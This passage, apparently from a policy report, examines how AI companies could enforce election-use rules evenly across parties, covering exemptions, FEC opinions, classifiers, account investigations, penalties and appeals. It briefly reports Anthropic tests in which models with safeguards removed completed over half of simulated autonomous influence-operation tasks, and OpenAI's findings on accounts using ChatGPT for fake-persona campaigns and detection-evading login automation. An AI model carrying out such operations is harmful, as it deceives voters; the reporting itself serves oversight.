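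Dropping the exemption for official work would be a mistake. People write to their representatives about lost pension checks and delayed passports, and they deserve an answer whether or not there's an election. A company could exempt replies to people who wrote first and apply its ordinary rule to unsolicited bulk mail, whoever sends it. Cole's office could then answer 5,000 letters with the model's help, but its bridge newsletter would fall under the same rule as Reed's. Cole would still gain some goodwill from the replies, as any officeholder does from answering letters.

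A milder option is to allow official newsletters except in the weeks before an election. Federal law already stops members of Congress who are on the ballot from sending mass mail at public expense during that period.

### Free services and election law

American election law also limits the special terms an AI company can offer. A corporation may not contribute to federal candidates, to parties or to committees that give to them. Contributions include services sold for less than the "usual and normal charge", the commercially reasonable price at the time. If a company sells Reed's campaign a $10,000 account for $2,000, it may have made an illegal contribution of $8,000. The ban doesn't cover gifts to super PACs, so federal law apparently lets a company give free access to one party's super PACs and refuse it to the other's.

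The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has ruled on several free offers from technology companies. In 2018, Microsoft wanted to give some of its email and office software customers free extra protection against hacking. Roll Call's *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018) lists the eligible customers as federal, state and local candidates, parties, campaign technology vendors, think tanks and nonprofits that promote democracy.

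The FEC's *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018) approved the plan because Microsoft had commercial reasons for it. A hacked campaign would damage Microsoft's brand, and the program would yield valuable data about security threats. A wish for publicity or goodwill would not have been enough. The commission also stressed that Microsoft would make the offer on a nonpartisan basis.

The Campaign Legal Center, a campaign finance watchdog, thought this reasoning would excuse almost anything. In its *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018), it noted that Microsoft charged its nonpolitical customers for the same services. It also cited research by Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor on how technology companies used cheap services to build relationships with politicians to help their lobbying. By Microsoft's logic, it argued, a caterer could give a campaign free liquor because running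 out would hurt the caterer's reputation. This objection applies with some force to AI companies, any of which could argue that a campaign's misuse of its model would hurt its brand.

Google's request in 2022 was more contentious. The company proposed a pilot that would let candidates, parties and leadership PACs (committees that politicians use to support other candidates) send bulk email without screening by Gmail's spam detection. Recipients would be asked on each sender's first message whether they wanted to keep receiving its email, and later messages would go to the inbox unless they opted out. A committee would have to apply from the email address it had registered with the FEC and honor requests to unsubscribe within 24 hours. The pilot would run until January 2023, after the midterms.

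FEC records show more than 2,500 comments on the request and on two draft opinions. One letter, *Comments in Opposition to Advisory Opinion Request 2022‐14*, argued that the pilot would be a contribution to Republicans. Republican senators had accused Gmail's filter of bias against their party. If the filter did catch more Republican email, switching it off for everyone would help Republicans more, even though both parties could join on the same terms.

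The commission approved the pilot by four votes to one (MediaPost, *FEC Gives Google Green Light*). In *Advisory Opinion 2022-14* (2022), the FEC reasoned that Gmail was free for everyone, so its usual charge was zero and Google was giving no discount. Google also had commercial reasons for starting with political committees, such as being able to verify their identity. As with Microsoft, the commission noted that the offer was nonpartisan. It required equal access but did not ask which party would gain more.

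The FEC's alternative draft, *Draft AO 2022-14 (Google LLC) Draft B* (2022), would have found the pilot illegal. It noted that the commission had never approved a free, enhanced service for political committees alone. It also suggested that Google's motives may have been partly political, citing a Republican senator's letter to Google in April and a bill that two others introduced in June, about two weeks before Google filed its request.

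Offering the same terms to all parties helps a company argue that those terms aren't campaign contributions, but it may not be enough. In 1996 the online service CompuServe proposed free accounts for every federal candidate, and the FEC still treated them as contributions because CompuServe normally charged for accounts.

A campaign that uses the free version of ChatGPT on the same terms as everyone else is probably in the same position as a campaign with a Gmail account. Free business accounts for campaigns would be more like CompuServe's offer, unless the AI company had a convincing commercial reason for them. It's less clear how the law treats an exemption from a usage policy. If OpenAI charged a vendor the full price but let it write bulk fundraising texts, there would be no discount, yet the permission could be worth more than the account. Neither the Microsoft nor the Google opinion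 addresses this. Each also protects only the company that requested it and anyone doing essentially the same thing, so an AI company with a new kind of offer should request its own opinion first, as Google did.

### Who got special access in 2026

The offers OpenAI publicized before the midterms went to people who run or report on elections. OpenAI gave state election authorities and registered makers of voting systems free special access to its models for cyber defense. OpenAI Academy held a workshop in Washington for journalists, *ChatGPT 201 For Midterms*, and has a training community for public servants, *Government (United States)*. Neither OpenAI's election page, updated on October 20, nor Anthropic's April summary of its election safeguards mentions special access or training for campaigns. Either company could still have private arrangements with campaigns.

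Some campaigns got AI training from their own side, such as *AI 101 for Political Campaigns*, a free course from a Democratic training group. The group can openly favor its party, unlike an AI company that claims to be neutral. If an AI company provided instructors or free accounts for such a course, it would need to offer Republican groups the same, and it might still have to show the FEC a commercial reason.

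### A procedure for granting exemptions

A company that wants to grant exemptions evenly could do the following:

1. Write the criteria before considering any applicant, and publish them. Google's requirements for its pilot are a good model, because an outsider could check most of them and none depended on party. "Grassroots" would need a definition that two reviewers would apply in the same way.
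2. Test each decision with the party swapped. One reviewer sees the real application, and another sees a copy in which the party, candidates and clients belong to the other side. If they disagree, the company should find out why before it decides. It should also estimate how many applicants from each party could meet the criteria, since a swap won't reveal that 40 vendors qualify on one side and three on the other.
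3. Set an expiry date that falls after the election, so that no campaign loses a tool in the middle of a race. Renewal should require a new application under the criteria then in force.
4. Publish a list of exemptions as the company grants them, with the holder, the permitted use, the reasons and the dates. The other side can then apply for the same terms while they are still useful. Some vendors will object to revealing their plans, but the list can leave out prices and technical details.

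## Detecting prohibited campaign use

A rule affects only the campaigns whose violations the company finds. The company can look for violations in the request itself, in patterns across many conversations, in an account's history, in outsiders' complaints and in public records. Each source is incomplete. A request for a fundraising email usually doesn't show how many donors will receive it, and a campaign's spending reports identify the campaign but don't include anything it wrote. Partisan bias can also differ from source to source, so a company that checks only its classifier for bias may miss bias in the complaints it receives.

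### The model's own refusals

The model can decline a request before anyone at the company knows about it. It can draw on the current conversation, any files the user uploaded, and instructions from the company or a developer. It usually has no record of what the user's colleague asked from another account an hour earlier. Refusals therefore work best when the request itself is clearly wrong, such as a request to invent a quotation from a candidate.

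In its April 2026 test of election rules, Anthropic used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, with one mistake.

A test of this size could miss a gap between the parties even if Anthropic had reported results for each. If 150 of the legitimate requests came from each party's campaigns, a model that wrongly declined 1% of one party's requests would still have a better than one in five chance of getting all 150 right. But campaigns that make thousands of requests a week would notice that gap.

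Anthropic's other, harder test simulated influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. Each simulated conversation followed the steps a bad actor might take over several turns. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. Lower scores make sense here because each step can look innocent by itself. Anthropic didn't break down the results by party, though a breakdown would be more informative for this test than for the other one because there are enough mistakes to compare.

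The company also tested whether its models could plan and run an entire influence operation without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place. When the safeguards were removed, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more restricted model, completed more than half of the tasks. Autonomous operations could make some violations easier to detect, because a single record may cover the whole operation if one agent writes, tailors and posts the messages.

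Anthropic ran all of these tests before its current, narrower election rules took effect, so they don't show how well a model follows those rules. *Elections and AI in 2024* (Anthropic, 2024) reports that the company and outside experts also tested for "parity across candidates and issues" during the 2024 elections, but gives no parity scores.

### Counting violations by topic

A company can group conversations by subject to find patterns that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic's Clio tool, for example, condenses raw conversations into topic clusters. An analyst might notice a growing cluster of requests for fundraising emails, even if nobody had thought to build a classifier for them. The company would still have to find out who sent the requests and whether they broke a rule.

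Anthropic used Clio to study how people used Claude during the week of the 2024 presidential election. In about two-thirds of election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyze politics, policies or political data. A small proportion broke the rules, mostly through political campaigning, which Anthropic prohibited altogether at the time. Its current policy would allow some of that work, so a fall in violations since 2024 wouldn't necessarily mean users had changed their behavior.

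Anthropic analyzed 250,000 conversations before the 2026 midterms with a later tool, Anthropic Insights. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes these as a random sample of US consumer conversations on Claude.ai from September 21 to 27. Anthropic found that 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% touched on elections or voting.

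The 0.002% of conversations that broke the company's election rules must be a share of the whole sample, or about five conversations, because 0.002% of the roughly 1,275 election conversations is far less than one conversation. If all five were election conversations, about one in 255 of those broke the rules, which sounds much less reassuring than the rate of one in 50,000 for the whole sample.

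Sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be from one in 150,000 to one in 21,000. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's 0.01% figure for requests for voting recommendations was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% figure is also an upper end, the sample may have contained only one violation.

The tool's mistakes could matter as much as sampling error. If Insights mislabeled one in 100,000 permitted conversations as a violation, it would produce two or three false violations in this sample, about half the total.

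Five cases are too few to show whether violations help one party more often than the other. If each violation were equally likely to help either party, all five would help the same one about one time in 16. At the same rate, a sample of 10 million conversations would contain about 200 violations, and a split of 115 to 85 would then be hard to attribute to chance. That comparison would still omit violations that help neither party and campaigns that reach Claude through business software, which the consumer sample didn't cover.

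### Classifiers and false flags

A classifier can score each conversation, and the company can choose the minimum score that triggers a flag. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more permitted work.

If 200 of 10 million conversations break the rules, a classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other conversations will produce 190 correct flags and about 10,000 wrong ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct.

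Human review therefore decides most outcomes. At three minutes per flag, reviewers would need more than 500 hours to review this set. If they upheld 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones, they would penalize about 180 violators and 500 innocent users. To keep wrongful penalties to one in ten, they could uphold only about 20 of the 10,000 wrong flags. If they upheld wrong flags against one party's supporters twice as often as against the other's, enforcement would be uneven even if the classifier had no partisan bias.

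A company can reduce the number of wrong flags by first selecting the conversations about elections. If these made up 0.51% of the total, as at Anthropic, 51,000 of the 10 million conversations would remain. If those included all 200 violations and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, the classifier would wrongly flag only about 50 conversations, and nearly 80% of its flags would be correct.

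The error rate would probably rise, because permitted campaign work looks much more like a violation than a recipe does. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of election conversations, it would produce about 1,000 wrong flags, and only 16% of all its flags would be correct. That would still be a big improvement, but it depends on the first filter recognizing both parties' campaign work equally well.

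The number of wrong flags will also rise as the election approaches. By Anthropic's figures, the share of conversations about elections was about ten times higher on Election Day than in September. If the classifier still wrongly flagged 2% of them, wrong flags would also rise about tenfold, when reviewers had the least time.

Requiring several flags before investigating an account should help, but less than it would if classifier errors were random. If random errors affected 0.1% of conversations, a user with 50 permitted conversations would have only about a one in 50,000 chance of getting three or more wrong flags. But a speechwriter whose permitted work is wrongly flagged on Monday will probably be wrongly flagged again for similar work on Tuesday. Repeated flags can therefore mean either that someone keeps breaking the rule or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake about the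 same person.

Anthropic has reviewers audit its automated systems. To find missed violations, they also need to read conversations the classifier didn't flag. A random sample would be nearly useless, because the classifier in this example misses only ten violations in 10 million conversations. Reviewers would learn more from conversations that scored just below the flagging threshold, chosen in equal numbers from each party's campaigns.

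### Why scale requires more than one conversation

Even a better classifier can't always tell from a single request whether a user is violating OpenAI's ban on scaled messaging. If a volunteer for Reed, the invented Republican candidate, asks ChatGPT for one email to parents about school closures, the request looks the same whether it is the campaign's only one that week or one of 300. Even a request for 50 versions may not be a violation, since the user could be a marketing student.

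To judge scale, an AI company has to count related requests across conversations and accounts. Ideally, it would also know how many people received the messages, but campaigns generally send email and texts through other companies' systems. The AI company can therefore count versions of a message more reliably than recipients, which is a good reason to define "scaled" by the number of versions.

Linking accounts can also cause errors. Campaigns often share scripts from their national party, so volunteers who have never met may submit nearly identical text. If one party writes its materials centrally and the other leaves them to local campaigns, the first will look more coordinated. Investigators should check whether similar requests come from a common template before treating them as evidence of one large operation.

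### Investigating accounts

Company investigators can compare an account's requests over time, look for related accounts and search online for the resulting content. OpenAI's threat report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) shows how this works. It describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI banned after concluding they likely originated in China.

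The first group wrote comments and made images blaming AI data centers for higher electricity bills. Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese but posed as Americans from various backgrounds. They also asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms and uploaded a report about building accounts that could evade detection. OpenAI matched their material to posts on X by accounts that were likely fake.

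The second group criticized American tariffs and technology policy, and often requested large, specific numbers of short comments. Its users' vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish exactly who they worked for. OpenAI also found that an X account in the network had shared images from an earlier Chinese operation, but judged this insufficient to prove a connection. Most posts from these campaigns got little or no engagement.

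These cases show why refusals alone are not enough. ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but the same accounts obtained plenty of other material. A classifier that detected only political language could also have missed the requests for login code. Anthropic's new policy covers such requests because its section on deception, according to the company, includes building tools and infrastructure for influence operations.

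The cases are weaker evidence that OpenAI can enforce its ban on bulk campaign messages. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the users were breaking a rule before they wrote anything political. They also invented personas that investigators could expose. A House campaign that sends honest emails under its own name leaves no such clues, so an investigator would have to rely mainly on the number of messages.

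The two campaigns were about tariffs and data centers' effect on electricity bills, which many Americans sincerely complain about. OpenAI acknowledges that foreign operations exploit such concerns. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in data centers. If it used these cases to train a classifier, it would need to add honest messages making the same arguments, so that the classifier learned to detect fake identities rather than opposition to data centers.

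### Campaigns that use a vendor

An AI company may not know that a campaign is using its model through a vendor's software. When campaign staff ask the software for a fundraising email, it sends the request to the model under the vendor's account. Unless the request names the candidate, the AI company may know only which vendor sent it.

This makes it harder to judge how much each campaign is ordering. The company sees one customer ordering 120 emails, whether forty campaigns ordered three each or one campaign ordered them all. It might wrongly investigate the vendor in the first case and miss Cole's violation in the second.

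An AI company could require political vendors to tag each request with a code that identifies the client without naming it. The company could then count messages per campaign, and ask the vendor for a name only if it opened an investigation. Vendors may object that even coded records reveal how busy their clients are, but without the codes the company would have to judge all of a vendor's clients together.

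In 2024, Anthropic audited how customers used its own developer interface. For customers who reached Claude through Amazon or Google, it worked with those companies to detect election-related harms. If the two sets of checks differ and one party's vendors mostly use a cloud provider, the parties will face different levels of scrutiny. Anthropic and its cloud partners can test for this by sending the same requests through each route and comparing which ones are flagged.

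### Outside reports and public filings

Voters, journalists and rival campaigns can see things that the AI company can't, including the messages voters receive. A recipient who gets six versions of the same text has evidence that the campaign is producing messages at scale. But recipients can rarely prove that AI wrote a message, and they can't tell which company's model the campaign used. A report is therefore a reason for the company to check its own records, but it isn't enough by itself to justify a penalty.

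Campaign finance filings, by contrast, list a committee's name, the company it paid, the amount, the date and a stated purpose, but not the work done with the AI tool. They also miss a lot of use. Federal committees have to itemize payments to a supplier only once the total exceeds $200, so a short subscription may not appear. A volunteer's free account won't appear either, nor will a consultant's subscription that the campaign pays for as part of a larger bill.

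A payment to OpenAI is not evidence of a violation, so campaign finance filings are more useful for checking whether the company is looking at campaigns from both parties. If its investigators have opened cases on 12 campaigns that all support one party, while the filings show customers in both, the company should find out how the investigators chose those campaigns.

### Election war rooms

In late October 2026, OpenAI announced an Election Operations Center, or "war room", that would combine several of these functions for the midterms and stay active until officials had counted all the votes. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election 'war room' to monitor products during midterm races*, describes its focus as preventing rogue behavior by OpenAI's models and uses that violate the company's terms. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, reported that other companies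 did the same.

WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) quotes Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, as saying the center would help its teams "respond quickly to emerging issues and enforce our policies". Lawson's examples of misuse involved deception, not ordinary campaigns' bulk email. One safeguard produced cartoons when users asked for realistic images of events such as long voting lines. This makes even enforcement easier because the system doesn't have to guess which party an image would help or whether the user means to deceive anyone. It also inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would.

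A war room can help a company respond faster, which matters when a false claim about polling places is spreading. But reviewers will have less time for each decision, and personal contacts may influence them more. If one party's lawyers can phone the war room while the other's have to use a web form, the first party's complaints will get quicker attention. The company could give both parties' committees the same contact details, log every complaint, and compare response times by party each day.

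### How party can influence detection

A classifier's training examples can introduce unintended bias. Schneier on Security's *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side would use AI much more than the other in 2026, with Republicans looking better placed to do so. If Republicans did use AI much more, a company's confirmed violations might come mostly from their campaigns. A classifier trained on those violations could learn to treat Republican messages as suspicious, find more Republican violations, and supply more one-sided examples for the next version.

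The company can count its training examples by party, separately for violations and permitted uses. If most of the violations come from one party, it should add permitted messages from that party so that party affiliation alone doesn't predict the label. It also needs to relabel old examples when the rule changes. For example, Rijo highlighted that Anthropic dropped its ban on personalized targeting. A classifier trained under the old rule might keep flagging honest targeted messages, and the party that used more of them would then get more false positives.

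Even with balanced examples, a classifier might treat a party's typical phrases, such as "secure the border" or "reproductive freedom", as signs of prohibited campaigning, although either could appear in a permitted speech. Swapping the candidates' names and parties in a message and scoring it again will reveal some bias, but can miss bias caused by slogans because they stay the same. The company should therefore also collect several thousand real, permitted messages of similar kinds from each party and compare how often the classifier flags them. With 3,000 from each party, false positive rates of 1% and 2% would produce about 30 and 60 wrong flags, a gap too large to attribute to chance.

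Lists of suspicious links and domains are easier to inspect, but a mistaken warning on WinRed's or ActBlue's links would hurt only one party. For each political site on a list, the company can record who added it, when and on what evidence, then apply the same test to the other party's nearest equivalent. The evidence may justify listing sites on only one side. For example, if criminals have copied only one platform's donation page, the company should list the fake addresses but not the real platform's.

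Opponents can use mass reporting to create the appearance of a serious problem. Five hundred complaints about Cole's campaign may describe the same email and come from a single group chat. The company should count them as one allegation and rank allegations by their evidence. It can also track what share of complaints against each party turn out to be correct. If 40% of complaints against Republicans hold up but only 5% of those against Democrats do, Democrats are probably the target of more weak or malicious complaints. Reviewing some campaigns that nobody has reported would show whether the company is missing other violations because it focuses on complaints.

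A company that uses spending disclosures to choose whom to investigate will put more scrutiny on campaigns that report their AI use openly. If one party's campaigns buy subscriptions directly and the other's rely on consultants, the company will investigate the first party more often for the same conduct. To check whether this is justified, the company can review a random sample of its political customers, including vendors, whether or not they appear in the filings. If direct buyers break the rules no more often than the rest, disclosure is a poor reason to investigate them first.

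## Deciding cases, penalties and appeals

After a system flags an account, someone has to decide whether the account broke a rule, which penalty to apply and whether to reverse that penalty on appeal. These decisions take more judgment than counting messages, and the person making them can often tell which candidate the account supports.

### From a flag to an appeal

Suppose a classifier flags the ChatGPT account of Cole, the invented Democratic candidate, because Cole's staff produced 60 fundraising emails in a week. The reviewer should first check whether these were 60 versions for 60 groups of donors, which would break OpenAI's rule, or 60 successive drafts of one email, which might not. The reviewer can usually tell from the conversations, because staff who are redrafting an email tell the model what to fix.

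The reviewer then has to match the conduct to a specific clause in the version of the rules in force at the time. Cole's staff won't know what to dispute if OpenAI tells Cole only that the account engaged in "political campaigning", but if OpenAI cites the 60 emails and their dates, the staff can show that the emails were drafts.

OpenAI's penalties include warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, according to its help article on account restrictions. OpenAI warns users first for some violations and lets them correct the problem, but it doesn't specify whether campaigning is one of these. Anthropic can also slow or limit an account. It warns customers who use its developer interface when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds. If those thresholds are counts rather than percentages, a vendor with forty campaigns could reach them sooner than a vendor with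 two, even if its clients behave better.

OpenAI says only that it "may" notify users with its reasons, which makes notice less certain than it should be. A software developer in Kazakhstan reported in *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, that OpenAI had deactivated the developer's organization without naming a violation, denied the appeal within a day and ruled out any further appeal. This is one user's unconfirmed account and doesn't involve politics, but a campaign treated the same way could not tell a mistake from bias.

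OpenAI added an appeal mechanism to its terms in November 2023 (Bai, 2023, *OpenAI tightens security and adds appeal mechanism for suspended accounts*). Users now appeal through a link in the notification email or through a form. Anthropic's users have to log in to the banned account to reach the appeal form. Both procedures are designed for cases where losing access harms the account holder. A campaign that uses the model through a vendor's software has no account of its own, so it depends on the vendor to appeal.

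OpenAI's help article doesn't specify who hears an appeal. Anthropic sends appeals to its Safeguards team, which also runs detection and enforcement. Appeals correct some mistakes. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* shows roughly one reversal for every ten appeals in the first half of 2026.

Even a successful appeal can come too late. OpenAI's page about Britain's Online Safety Act sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing appeals. If OpenAI applied that target to Cole, it might not answer an appeal filed on October 21, 2026 until November 4, the day after the election. In the last month of a race, a company could promise a decision within 48 hours. It could also let the campaign keep using the model for speeches and internal memos during the appeal, since nobody disputes that those uses are allowed.

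### How discretion can hide unequal treatment

Suppose OpenAI finds 100 violators in each party, all with clean records and similar conduct. It bans 60 Republicans and warns 40, but bans 30 Democrats and warns 70. The Republicans are twice as likely to lose their accounts, although OpenAI detected violators in both parties equally well and a report that counted bans and warnings together would show 100 enforcement actions for each party.

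A reviewer can justify almost any ban by calling the violation severe, and almost any warning by noting that the campaign cooperated. Both reasons are legitimate, so bias in penalties shows only when someone compares many similar cases.

The same penalty can also do more harm depending on when it falls. A seven-day suspension in February does a campaign very little harm, while one that starts on October 27 lasts until Election Day. If reviewers process one party's cases later in the year, they will do that party more damage without choosing harsher penalties. A company comparing penalties by party should also compare how many days of access each campaign lost in the final month.

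Enforcement should leave some room for discretion, because a volunteer who misread the help page deserves a milder response than a consultant who opened five new accounts to get around a block.

### Acting on suspicion

Anthropic's new clause lets it penalize users it suspects of a violation, while the old clause required it to "learn" of a violation first. Rijo observed that the new clause also adds two milder responses, a warning and a limit, to the earlier list of throttling, suspension and termination.

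There is a good case for the change. An AI company can't search a campaign's office or question its staff, so it rarely knows anything for certain. If an account seems to be producing false polling locations two days before an election, waiting for proof would defeat the purpose of the rule. With the old wording, Anthropic may also have promised more than it could deliver, because its reviewers presumably always acted on probabilities.

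The argument against the clause is that it allows the harshest penalty on the weakest evidence. Someone who suspects a violation may rely partly on beliefs about who tends to cheat, and those beliefs often follow party lines. An accused campaign can answer a specific finding much more easily than it can disprove a suspicion. OpenAI's wording is a little more demanding, since the company reserves the right to withhold access where it "reasonably" believes this is necessary. Anthropic's clause doesn't require the suspicion to be reasonable.

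Anthropic could address both concerns by requiring stronger evidence for harsher penalties. It could warn or briefly limit an account on suspicion, but close it only after a reviewer has confirmed the violation and recorded the evidence. Anthropic may already do this. It has yet to apply the clause in a general election campaign.

### Dean.Bot

OpenAI's best-known penalty in a political campaign was against a vendor, the startup Delphi. In January 2024, We Deserve Better, a super PAC supporting Dean Phillips for the Democratic presidential nomination, hired Delphi to build Dean.Bot, which let website visitors talk in real time with an imitation of Phillips's voice. Spectrum News (2024) reported that the site told them they were talking to an AI bot that might make mistakes.

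The Washington Post asked the super PAC's co-founder, Matt Krisiloff, about OpenAI's ban on campaign use. He told the Post that he then asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. The Post published its story, and late on Friday, January 19, OpenAI suspended Delphi's account. In response, Delphi took the bot offline four days before the New Hampshire primary.

OpenAI cited its rules against political campaigning and against impersonating people without their consent, and accused the developer, Delphi, of "knowingly violating" them. Delphi accepted the penalty but in effect disputed that it had broken the rules knowingly. GigaLaw's *OpenAI Bans Developer Over Bot Mimicking Presidential Candidate* reports that co-founder Dara Ladjevardian told the Post the company had "incorrectly" believed the terms allowed a political action committee to clone the candidate it supported.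 Delphi apologized and banned all political organizations from its own platform, so the penalty led to campaigns in both parties losing access to a vendor.

OpenAI had good grounds to act because its rules already prohibited campaign chatbots. It's less clear that removing the account was the right penalty. If Delphi had made an honest mistake and had already replaced ChatGPT as Krisiloff requested, OpenAI imposed its harshest penalty for a violation that had ended. The impersonation charge depended on whether Phillips had consented, and the Phillips campaign didn't respond to Spectrum News.

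Krisiloff had been chief of staff to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had declined to invest in Phillips's campaign, according to The New Republic's *The A.I. Bot Version of Dean Phillips Is Way Better*. There's no evidence that the connection kept OpenAI from acting sooner, or that OpenAI was strict in order to avoid looking partial. The Post linked the suspension to its own article, which suggests the simpler problem that a presidential candidate's bot attracts reporters, while OpenAI may never notice a similar bot in a House race.

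Nobody has shown that OpenAI knowingly allowed a comparable product. The Nation (2024) described "Ashley", an AI caller that the startup Civox made for the Pennsylvania congressional candidate Shamaine Daniels, and a similar caller from Votivate. But it doesn't identify the models behind them, so neither is evidence that OpenAI was lenient. Daniels was also a Democrat, so leniency toward Ashley would have shown inconsistency, not a preference for the other party. FiscalNote, which OpenAI had treated more gently the year before, is a poor comparison because its case concerned advertising copy.

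### GIPPR

The other well-known complaint came from conservatives in 2023. The makers of the TUSK web browser had used OpenAI's technology to build GIPPR, a chatbot that answered from a conservative perspective and was named after Ronald Reagan's nickname. About a month after its release, TUSK announced that OpenAI had forced it to shut the bot down.

According to Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK said OpenAI forced it to shut down GIPPR, its conservative chatbot, citing policies on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". Coordinated inauthentic behavior usually means groups of accounts working together while hiding who runs them. TUSK's founder, Jeff Bermant, argued that the real reason was political, because GIPPR didn't share what he saw as ChatGPT's leftist agenda. OpenAI hadn't responded when Fox Business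 published the story, so it gives only TUSK's account.

TUSK's account raises a fair question, because it openly marketed GIPPR as conservative and a chatbot isn't deceptive merely because of its views. But OpenAI may have had evidence that TUSK left out, such as how the bot presented itself to users. Testing Bermant's claim would require finding a liberal chatbot with the same design that OpenAI had allowed to keep running. Bermant instead compared GIPPR with ChatGPT, which is better evidence of bias in ChatGPT's answers than of how OpenAI treats its customers. GIPPR later returned inside TUSK's browser, according to *TUSK AI*, a company press release carried by News Channel Nebraska.

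GIPPR also wasn't clearly a case of campaign use, since TUSK presented it as a general chatbot and not as support for a candidate. GIPPR and Dean.Bot don't show that OpenAI penalizes both sides evenly, because they were different products judged under different rules, and two cases would be too few to show balance even if they had been comparable.

### Safeguards for reviewers

The simplest safeguard is a written penalty scale. One for OpenAI's rule might look like this:

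| Violation | First time | Second time |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk or tailored messages under the campaign's own name | Warning that cites the messages | Seven-day limit on campaign writing |
| Public campaign chatbot | 24 hours to take it offline | 30-day suspension |
| New accounts opened to avoid a penalty | 30-day suspension | Closure |
| Fake supporters or endorsements | Closure | Closure of any new accounts |

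Under this scale, Delphi would have had a day to take Dean.Bot offline before losing its account. Reviewers could depart from the scale if they gave a written reason, and the company could compare those departures by party. The scale's weakness is that reviewers still choose which row applies, so a reviewer who wanted to punish Cole could describe a volunteer's second account as an attempt to avoid a penalty.

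A company can also remove the names of parties and candidates before a reviewer sees the case. This works well for rules about scale. To decide whether Cole's staff wrote 60 versions of an email, a reviewer needs the number of messages, their timing and how similar they are, but doesn't need most of the text.

Hiding names from reviewers works badly for rules about deception. If an ad accuses "Candidate A" of voting to cut Medicare, the reviewer needs the candidate's name to check the voting record and judge whether the claim is misleading. Impersonation is even harder to review blind, because nobody could have decided the Dean.Bot case without knowing who Phillips was. Hiding names therefore helps OpenAI, whose rule is mainly about scale, more than it helps Anthropic, whose rule is mainly about deception.

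Content can also reveal the party after the names are gone. An email that promises to protect abortion rights and links to ActBlue almost certainly comes from a Democrat. The link is easy to delete, but removing the mention of abortion as well may leave reviewers too little to judge. The company can measure the problem by asking reviewers to guess the party after each case. The blinding works if they are right about half the time, but does little if they are right 90% of the time.

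Requiring two reviewers to agree before a ban will prevent many wrongful bans. If each would wrongly uphold 10% of mistaken flags, and their errors were independent, both would uphold only 1%. But more violators will also avoid a ban, because two independent reviewers who each recognize 90% of real violations will agree on only 81% of them. Reviewers' errors often aren't independent, though. Two people from the same office with the same politics may make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong decision look more reliable.

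A company can look for bias that survives these steps by taking closed cases, swapping the parties as with exemptions, and giving the rewritten cases to reviewers who haven't seen the originals. This takes many cases because reviewers differ in strictness. If reviewers banned 60 of 200 accounts in the original cases and 90 of 200 in the rewritten ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 20 of each, the same percentages could easily be. Some cases can't be swapped convincingly because the parties differ in their issues, slogans and supporting groups.

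An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision. That person should see the evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, so they are less likely to defer to it. A new reviewer won't help much if both reviewers work for a manager who wants few reversals, or if the company's guidance is slanted. The company could send a sample of political appeals to outside reviewers acceptable to both parties, but those outsiders would then be reading campaigns' private conversations.

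### Money and conflicts of interest

An AI company may have a financial reason to be lenient with violators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke Anthropic's rules accounted for an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The estimate comes from the company's filing for its stock market listing, which doesn't identify these customers. Campaigns' own accounts are probably too small to influence a company's decisions, but a vendor that serves hundreds of one party's campaigns is a more valuable customer.

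AI companies and their leaders also spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state regulation of AI, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. These figures leave out most of the 2026 campaign, so the final totals are probably higher.

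Both groups support Republican and Democratic candidates, so this spending gives the companies no obvious reason to favor either party overall. Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. That donation was clearly partisan, but Brockman gave as an individual, and there's no public evidence that any of this money affected a decision about a campaign's account.

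The spending does create a conflict of interest. Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. If a classifier had flagged Bores's ChatGPT account, OpenAI's staff would have been judging a candidate whose defeat their own president was funding. Anthropic would face the same problem with a candidate whom Public First Action opposes. A comparison of the parties would miss unfair treatment of such candidates if it fell evenly on both parties.

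A reviewer who has worked or donated in a race can step aside from cases involving it. Recusal isn't enough when the donor is the company or its president, because every reviewer works for them. A company could list the races in which it or its executives have spent money and have outsiders decide any serious penalty in those races. It should also keep its lobbyists out of individual cases and log any contact they have with reviewers.

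### Pressure from government

Officials can influence enforcement without writing a law. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had ranked Donald Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that this might amount to deceptive business practices and demanded many internal documents.

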